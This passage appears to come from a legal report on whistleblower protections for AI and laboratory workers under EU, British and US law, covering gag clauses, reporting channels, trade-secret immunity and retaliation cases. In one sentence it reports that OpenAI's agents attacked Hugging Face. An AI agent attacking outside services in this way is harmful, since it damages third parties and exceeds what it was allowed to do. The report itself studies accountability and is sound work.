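Her position is weaker before the release. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. They also warn that national laws may take time to reflect Article 87. An employer might argue that the national statute still lists only the older fields of EU law, and a court would have to decide how far Article 87 overcomes that omission.

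### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online channel for insiders, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports, with documents, in any EU language. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of another AI system that the Office supervises, can use it. A secure inbox lets the Office ask questions without learning who sent the report.

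The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the person within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised the Office on the channel's policies, says that three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

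The tool invites reports of harmful practices as well as breaches of the AI Act, but the directive does not protect all of these reports. An insider could use the tool as intended to report a danger that breaks no law, and have no claim if her employer dismisses her. SB 53's internal channels have a similar mismatch.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office is the safest recipient. Koivula and Koch expected people who report to national authorities to have the strongest protection, but the directive's text gives the same protection to people who report to EU bodies. A cautious lawyer would check that the relevant country has included that rule in its law.

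The Office cannot give anyone her job back, which is a matter for national courts. It also cannot prevent a company from working out who reported, although someone who reports anonymously keeps her legal protection if her employer later identifies her. It has limited staff to investigate reports. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that fewer than a third of the Office's employees work on AI safety. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative warned that the Office's ability to enforce the law was still unproven. That warning remains reasonable because the Office gained its full enforcement powers only in August 2026.

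A whistleblower also needs to choose the right form. The Office runs two other channels for complaints about AI, and both require the complainant's name, according to PPC Land. On the channel for companies that build on someone else's model, the company under investigation can get access to the file to defend itself.

People outside the EU can use the whistleblower tool, but the directive protects them only if EU law governs their contracts, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. A tester in California who told only the AI Office might have no protection in either the EU or the United States. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. She would be safer if she also told California's Attorney General.

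### A laboratory scientist in Germany

"Public health" is one of the ten fields in the European Union's directive. The annex defines it as rules on blood, tissues and organs, medicines, patients' rights, and tobacco. Laboratory safety is not included, so a laboratory worker must usually rely on another field, and which one is available depends on the organism.

Suppose a virologist at a private institute in Germany discovers a faulty exhaust filter, as the American technician did. If she works with bird flu, she can rely on EU animal health law, which requires laboratories to stop disease agents from escaping and reaching animals. If the virus is genetically modified, she can probably use the environmental field, which covers breaches of the laws listed in the EU's 2008 directive on environmental crime, including rules on containing genetically modified micro-organisms. The EU has since replaced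 both the containment rules and the 2008 directive, so her lawyer would have to trace the references to the current versions.

Other areas of law help in narrower situations. Sending a virus by road in unsafe packaging may breach the rules on transporting dangerous goods. A scientist at a vaccine company may be able to report a breach of the rules on medicines or clinical trials. Product safety law is more useful for reporting a defective product on the market than a dangerous laboratory experiment.

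If the virologist works with an unmodified human virus that animal health law does not cover, the directive may not protect her at all. The directive's list does not include the EU rules that protect workers from biological agents. It mentions worker safety only as a possible extension for the Commission to consider in a report due in December 2025. A separate EU directive from 1989 lets workers take concerns about their own safety to the responsible authority, but it does little for someone who is mainly worried about the safety of people living nearby.

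German law fills much of this gap. Its whistleblower statute covers breaches punishable by a fine if the rule broken protects life or health, which includes breaches of many of Germany's rules on biological agents at work. The virologist can report to her institute's internal office or directly to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice. Koivula and Koch explain that the external office can advise her on protection before she reports and can pass her information to the responsible authority.

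German law is much less helpful if nobody has broken a rule. If the authorities have properly approved an experiment to make a virus more transmissible, the whistleblower statute probably does not protect a researcher who reports it because she considers it too dangerous. In Ireland, she could rely on the danger itself as grounds for protection, and in France she could argue that the experiment threatened the public interest.

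The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would help some workers, though not the virologist with the broken filter, by creating new duties. It would require sellers of certain synthetic DNA to check that customers have a legitimate need for it. A screener who saw her company skip a check would then have a breach to report. She would be protected only if the final Act brought such reports under the whistleblower directive, as Article 87 does for AI, or if a national law already covered them.

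### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". This applies even if nobody has broken a law, and danger to one person is enough.

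The word "likely" may cause difficulty. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "more probable than not" in a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation. If a tribunal applied that reading to danger, the AI tester would need reasonable grounds to think that the model would probably endanger someone. She could reply that endangering people is not the same as harming them, since releasing the model may put people in danger even if an attack remains improbable.

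The Act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally leaves out volunteers, most job applicants and people who are genuinely in business for themselves, all of whom the EU directive protects. A contract term is void insofar as it tries to stop a worker making a protected disclosure. A worker dismissed for making such a disclosure can seek uncapped compensation. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until it decides the case. But the disclosure must have been the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to establish than retaliation under the EU's presumption.

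Britain's law is weakest on who may receive a report. A worker can most easily tell her employer or lawyer. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has officially listed for particular subjects, if she reasonably believes that the subject falls within that body's remit and that her allegation is substantially true. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for the same subjects as the regulators.

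The list works well for laboratories. It includes the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects high-containment laboratories, and it covers dangers that work poses to the public as well as to workers. A British technician could report the broken filter to the HSE regardless of which virus was in the room or who funded the research. On paper, that gives her simpler protection than her American or German counterpart has.

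No entry on the list in 2025 was written for frontier AI. The Information Commissioner covers personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has relevant experts, but it is not a regulator and was not on the list. The HSE's entry could cover a dangerous model if a tribunal read it literally, because developing a model is work and the public could be at risk. That argument would be ambitious, and the HSE may not know what to do with the report.

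Recent reform has not addressed this problem. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers can report, effective April 2026. It also provides for extending the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six. Campaigners have pressed for an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but bills to create one have not become law.

### A Google DeepMind researcher in London

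Suppose the tester works for Google DeepMind under an English contract and reasonably believes that its newest model endangers the public. British law protects her even if the company uses the model only internally, where the AI Act may not apply. The conditions for protection become stricter the further outside the company she takes her report.

| Whom she tells | When British law protects her |
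|---|---|
| Her manager | She meets the basic test of reasonable belief |
| Her lawyer, to get legal advice | The same |
| The AI Security Institute, under a company procedure that authorises staff to report there | The same, because the law treats this as a report to her employer |
| The HSE | She also reasonably believes that the danger is within its remit and that her allegation is substantially true |
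| The AI Security Institute without authorisation, the EU's AI Office or a journalist | She meets the stricter conditions for wider disclosures |

Under the stricter conditions, she must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, act reasonably in all the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. She must also meet one of three further conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, she reasonably expects retaliation if she does, or there is no prescribed person for the subject and she fears her employer would destroy the evidence. If the problem is exceptionally serious, she does not need to meet any of these three. Help with a biological weapon might qualify as exceptionally serious, but relying on that alone would be risky.

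The AI Office may be interested in her report because the amended AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). British law also includes breaches of foreign legal obligations among the subjects she can report. But the AI Office is not a prescribed person, and the EU directive doesn't protect her because English law governs her contract. Unless she fears retaliation or the loss of evidence, she would do better to email her manager first, keep proof of the email, and contact the AI Office if the company doesn't act.

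## Can contracts and secrecy law still silence a protected person?

Contracts and secrecy law can often still silence a protected person. A contract rarely overcomes the protection for a disclosure made to the right official, but people who are unsure of their rights may obey a contract that no court would enforce. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover the tester if she does not suspect that anyone has broken a law, even when she shows her results only to her own lawyer.

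### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that restricted what they could say for the rest of their lives. Its non-disclosure terms covered confidential information, and its non-disparagement terms forbade them to criticise the company, even on the basis of facts that were already public. Acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, in a report quoted by Willison (2024).

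Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left that April and refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he still had a duty to protect its confidential information.

The day after the Vox report, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said in a post, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

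Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider India reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, had Altman's signature, and Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed too. The signatures show that the company's leaders approved the terms, though they don't prove that Altman had read the clause. The same Vox story, which North County Cruisers reposted, described cases in which departing employees had only seven days to sign. That is very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings.

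Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from non-disparagement terms that bound only them. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

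1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

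The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

OpenAI whistleblowers also filed their complaint with the SEC that June. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a follow-up letter of 1 July asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC and required staff to waive federal whistleblower rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reports that they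 wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a non-disclosure clause.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Grassley wrote to OpenAI to ask how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. No charge or settlement over the agreements appears to have become public since then.

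### When a court will refuse to enforce an agreement

American courts normally hold adults to the contracts they sign, so an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement is safest when a statute overrides it. The federal contractor and grantee statutes override such agreements for the rights they create. So does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose protections cannot be waived by any "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment." That Act may soon matter more in AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

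California's general statute, section 1102.5, is less clear. It forbids employers from adopting "any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports of violations, but it does not mention contracts. LawAI thinks wording like this probably does not cover an individual agreement that isn't part of a wider company policy. The final version of SB 53 does mention contracts, but it protects only covered employees who report the dangers it defines.

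Where no statute applies, an employee can ask the judge not to enforce the agreement on grounds of public policy. Courts sometimes agree, depending largely on what she disclosed and to whom. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files, saying she needed them for a fraud case on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but ruled against her because she had taken files too indiscriminately for any such exception to cover her. A tester who gives an official one relevant report has a much stronger public-policy defense than one who downloads a whole shared drive.

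The threat of a lawsuit deters people even when the company would lose. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. An employee who does know still has to consider the cost of a lawsuit. A private AI company can also put pressure on her through her equity, which she can often sell only in sales the company arranges. The company could hurt her financially by excluding her from those sales, without suing her or cancelling any of her shares.

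Some people speak out despite a non-disclosure agreement. Christopher Wylie revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls him one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking such an agreement. His disclosures led to several federal inquiries.

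### What SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids

Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains that SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits any person from taking any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company for imposing such an agreement, even if it has not found an employee who stayed silent because of the agreement.

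The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Its enforcement against public companies for all kinds of violation then fell sharply. Cooley (2025) reports that 52 of the 56 such actions in the 2025 financial year came before the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, left in January. But the agency has not abandoned the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from blowing the whistle.

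The rule's main weakness for AI workers is that it protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. A company could comply by adding a sentence that lets staff contact the SEC, while still forbidding them to tell any other agency about a dangerous model. Like the rest of securities law, the rule would help the tester only if her company had misled investors. Bills now before Congress would create new whistleblower rights and stop AI companies from using contracts to waive them.

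### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

More than two years after OpenAI's reversal, researchers at Google DeepMind in London found a similar lifetime ban in their contracts. On 21 October 2026, the engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries and was breaking the ban by speaking. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it contained no exemption for protected disclosures, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He had complained about it in a formal protected disclosure in September, without result.

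On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, Google said it had removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires. It did not amend existing contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want those contracts amended too, because an executive's statement gives them less certainty than a change to the contract.

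British law already voids the clause where it would stop a protected disclosure. This would help a researcher who tells the right recipient about a danger to health or safety. It may not help someone who objects to military contracts on moral grounds, because an ethical objection may not concern any of the subjects the law lists. The clause may also silence people the law protects. One employee said of it, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people".

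Google's change falls short of the first principle in the Right to Warn letter because long-serving staff, who may know the most, still have the old terms. Google also says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Those channels may get a problem fixed, but they do not release a former employee who wants to warn the public from the old terms.

### Sharing information with outside safety groups

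In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The dispute shows that who receives a disclosure matters a great deal, even when nobody relies on a lifetime ban.

OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their reply that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside parties. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News'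 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The company then said that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company denied that the dismissals concerned safety warnings and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. But OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did wrong, so an outsider cannot tell whether they broke a clear rule or one that the company applied only afterwards.

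Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). California protects reports to the government or within the company. Bullock added that disclosures to private organisations probably shouldn't be protected, though he did not say that OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

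In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had lost his job for sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

Outside groups may understand a model better than any official does, which is why the Right to Warn letter asked companies to let staff approach such groups. Until a company or a legislature allows this, an employee who works with an outside group should get written permission that states what she may share. She can also take information about a breach of law to the California Attorney General, who sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents in the same week as the dismissals.

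### The limits of trade-secret immunity

Even someone with no contract can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge for disclosing a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), but only for confidential disclosures to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The limit on purpose applies to disclosures to lawyers as well as to officials. If the tester consults a lawyer because she suspects that the release broke SB 53, she has immunity even if the lawyer concludes that it did not. But if she accepts that the release was lawful and wants advice on how to warn the government, the immunity does not apply, because she is not investigating a suspected violation. Legal privilege would normally keep their conversation confidential, but it does not permit her to share the company's secrets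 with the lawyer.

California's SB 53 lets the tester tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken, and it bars her employer from punishing her for doing so. But if she suspects no violation, the federal immunity does not cover any trade secrets in her report. She would have a good argument that a disclosure expressly permitted by state law cannot be wrongful, but she might have to make it in court after the company had sued her.

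The word "solely" also gives a company grounds to contest the motive of a tester who reports a violation partly to slow down a competitor's product or to win a dispute about her pay. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset, because the immunity was a defence that the employee had to support with evidence.

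The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law. A company might instead sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the employee would then need one of the arguments against enforcing the contract. The Act does not excuse someone who obtained the information illegally, for example by using a colleague's password.

The Act does give employers a reason to tell staff about the immunity. A company that leaves it out of a confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the employee who signed it. The notice could mislead the tester if she thought the immunity covered reports of dangers as well as violations.

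Each new legal duty on developers widens both the immunity and the protection under section 1102.5. When a company breaks a promise in its safety framework and so violates SB 53, its employees can disclose relevant trade secrets in confidence to report the violation. Many laboratory reports raise no trade-secret problem. A university would struggle to argue that a failed filter test gained economic value from being secret. A private company's production method or customer list is more likely to qualify as a trade secret, so the DNA screener needs to be more careful than the technician.

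### Information that is dangerous in itself

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, but some information could also help an attacker. That risk is the best argument against letting employees decide for themselves what to reveal.

Model weights are the clearest case. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

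A description of a flaw can be harmful too. If the tester's report explains exactly how to defeat the model's safeguards, others may be able to use it as instructions until the company fixes the problem. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous is worse, because biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software. The tester may also lack the training to recognise which details in her results would matter to an expert. Sending the results to an official does not remove the risk, since data can be stolen from officials' computers and every extra copy is another target.

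Export controls restrict some technical information even when it isn't classified, including technology for producing certain pathogens. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. A Californian tester who sent restricted files to the EU's AI Office to report a danger could therefore break US law, because the EU's whistleblower protections would not authorize the export.

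Classified information has the strictest rules. Google announced a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, so some AI workers may now see dangers they cannot lawfully describe to an ordinary lawyer, a state official or their own manager. British law does not protect whistleblowers if the disclosure is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

These are strong reasons to control who receives dangerous details but much weaker reasons to block all reports, because an official can learn that a danger exists without learning how to reproduce it. LawAI proposes that legislators worried about secrets should protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. That office could take a short first report and then collect the sensitive evidence under its own legal powers.

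| Who reports | What a first report could contain | What to leave for investigators to collect |
|---|---|---|
| AI tester | The model, the date and type of test, the general level of help it gave, and who approved the release | Model weights, the prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the model's answers |
| Laboratory technician | The room, the failed filter tests, their dates, and whether experiments continued | Genetic sequences and experimental methods |
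| DNA screener | The order number, the date, and the check that the company skipped | The sequence that the customer ordered |

A short report can weaken the reporter's legal protection if it is vague, because the federal contractor statutes and New York law require a substantial and "specific" danger. An official may also find a vague warning easy to ignore. The reporter can usually describe events in detail without detailing methods. "The model gave expert-level help in three tests on these dates" is much more precise than "the model is dangerous", and it gives an attacker almost no useful information. She should also say where investigators can find further evidence.

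This approach requires a secure office to receive the evidence, and the United States has no federal office designed to receive evidence of AI dangers that break no law. The nearest equivalents are in classified work. Federal law protects employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors from retaliation when they lawfully tell certain recipients, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, about a substantial and specific danger. This partly fills the gap left by the federal contractor statutes, which exclude intelligence work, but the President enforces it, not the courts. An employee with classified evidence should ask the inspector general's office how to send it before sending any. A lawyer will need a security clearance and permission to read it.

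## What happens to people who report?

Most of the whistleblowers in the best-known cases suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half. Under a protective law, a whistleblower can bring a claim against her employer, but she usually has to prove it after she has lost her job, and her savings may run out or her visa expire before the case ends. It is much harder to say how often the law prevents retaliation, because there is no case to count when an employer decides not to dismiss someone.

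### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives.

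A field is blank if the sources did not settle it, so many of the figures are ranges. The low end is the figure if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the high end is the figure if all of them did.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
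| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

These people's motives overlapped. A third had a grudge, and only one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, may have acted for money alone. An employer that finds a grudge has therefore not shown that the report was false or that the person had no better reason to make it.

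Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. Legal protection depends on who receives the report, because each statute has its own list of recipients. Someone who is protected when she tells her manager may not be protected when she later tells a journalist.

Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low because the cases they chose were famous and because people were too distressed to plan carefully. Their proposal for an official advice body also relies on this general impression of distress. They did not compare people who had taken advice with people who had not, so the study can't show that advice improves outcomes.

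A more basic problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded. Retaliation is more likely to make the news than a manager fixing the problem, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower. But the sample also leaves out people who lost their jobs and whose warnings had no effect, and they may have fared worse. The figures are good evidence that retaliation is a serious risk, but Beri and Baker did not compare workers who had legal protection with workers who did not, so the figures can't show whether the law reduces that risk.

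One of the 30, Rick Bright, worked in biosecurity. He led the US agency that develops vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological weapons until the government moved him to a narrower job in April 2020. Bright said the move was punishment for resisting the promotion of unproven COVID-19 drugs, but the government denied this. Within weeks the Office of Special Counsel found reasonable grounds to believe him and recommended giving him his post back while it investigated. He never got it back and resigned that October. His protection as a federal scientist led to a settlement of his complaint in 2021.

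### Larger studies of retaliation and complaints

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The sample is larger than Beri and Baker's, but it too consists of cases that became public, and the figure is based on employees' allegations.

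Surveys of ordinary workers avoid the bias towards famous cases but have other problems. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, found that the share of American employees who said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 44 per cent in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2020. Such a large rise in three years suggests that the results depend heavily on how a survey defines retaliation and whom it reaches. These surveys also include minor reports and minor slights, so neither figure is a good estimate of what would happen to the AI tester.

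Complaints to the government have often failed. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. Only 3.6 per cent of employees won at the first stage, before OSHA, and 6.5 per cent won on appeal. Moberly attributed much of this to officials who read the statute narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof. His figures exclude settlements, which may have given some workers money without a ruling. They are also nearly 20 years old, and Congress has since widened the Act. But they show that employees can win very few cases even under a statute with a generous legal test.

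OSHA's record is a poor guide to the technician's chances, because her complaint under § 4712 would go to an inspector general. It is a more direct warning to a tester who relies on securities law, since a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint still begins at OSHA.

There is less evidence about trust inside AI companies. The anonymous signatures on the Right to Warn letter suggest that some staff feared the consequences of speaking, but they are weak evidence about the thousands who did not sign. A survey of how many staff know about and trust their company's reporting channel would need a representative sample, because people who volunteer for a questionnaire about whistleblowing are more likely than others to have a complaint.

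### Whether rewards bring useful reports

Rewards probably do increase reports of fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers them a reward, and 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But Beri and Baker also cite Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

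The 30 cases provide little evidence about financial motives, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The modest share with a financial motive may just reflect how rarely money was available.

Even people who can expect money often give other reasons for reporting. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. The most common motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. Those who won received a median of about $3 million, but interviewees generally felt that the money had not been worth the personal toll.

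All of this evidence concerns illegal conduct, so it does not show that a reward would lead a tester to report a danger that breaks no law.

### How a reporter proves the reason for a dismissal

Suppose the university dismisses the technician six weeks after she writes to the inspector general about the exhaust filter, and says it did so because she was often late. Under a rule that § 4712 borrows from federal employment law, she can establish that her report was a contributing factor by showing that the person who dismissed her knew of the report and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. She does not need an email in which her manager admits that the report was a factor.

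The university would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. In cases brought by federal employees, courts consider how strong the stated reason is, how much motive the managers had to retaliate, and how the employer treated similar workers who had not reported anything. Written warnings about lateness from before her report would help the university's case, while evidence that other technicians arrived just as late and kept their jobs would hurt it.

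The Supreme Court considered the employee's part of this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At the bank UBS, Trevor Murray wrote research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. He told his supervisor that traders were pressuring him to slant his reports in their favour. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very good review, recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. The bank said it was cutting staff after heavy losses.

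A jury found for Murray in 2017. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors they must find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility. Under a statute with this test, a manager who likes the tester could therefore still be liable for removing her because the product team will no longer work with her after her report.

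After the ruling, the appeals court threw out the verdict for Murray again in February 2025, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court thought this wording let the jury find for Murray even if his report had not contributed to that decision. It ordered a new trial, 13 years after he lost his job.

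*Murray* interprets only the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though lawyers will cite it in cases under other laws with similar wording. It does not help a private laboratory worker with a claim under section 11(c), which sets a harder test.

### Two dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. He said he sent the memo to a couple of board members after a security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. By his account, the alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said the company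 told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Both sides agree that he raised those concerns and that the company dismissed him, but no court has decided why it did so.

If OpenAI did say what Aschenbrenner remembers, he would have had unusually good evidence that the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. The company would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him just for sharing the other document. But this would have applied only if the memo was a protected disclosure, and it is doubtful that weak protection of model weights broke any law in 2024. A similar memo might qualify today if it showed that the company was breaking its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires to cover the security of unreleased weights.

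Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. The company says her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, reports that she denies discriminating against anyone and that she was on leave before her dismissal. Both articles rely on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

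Sayidali and colleagues add that Beiermeister had raised concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. They argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other staff will draw their own conclusions. Outsiders can't prove it, but in a lawsuit Beiermeister could demand evidence they never see, such as the date of the colleague's complaint, the investigator's notes and records of how the company treated other executives accused of the same thing. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if the complaint came before her objections, while hers would be much stronger if the investigation began only after them.

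Before any argument about motive, she would also have to show that the law protected her report. SB 53 would not help, because sexual content is not among the catastrophic risks it covers. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she could reasonably believe the launch would break a law, perhaps one that protects children.

### *Kim v. xAI*

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its owner SpaceX on 9 June 2026, nine months after xAI dismissed him. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in a California state court, gives only Kim's side. No court appears to have ruled on his allegations.

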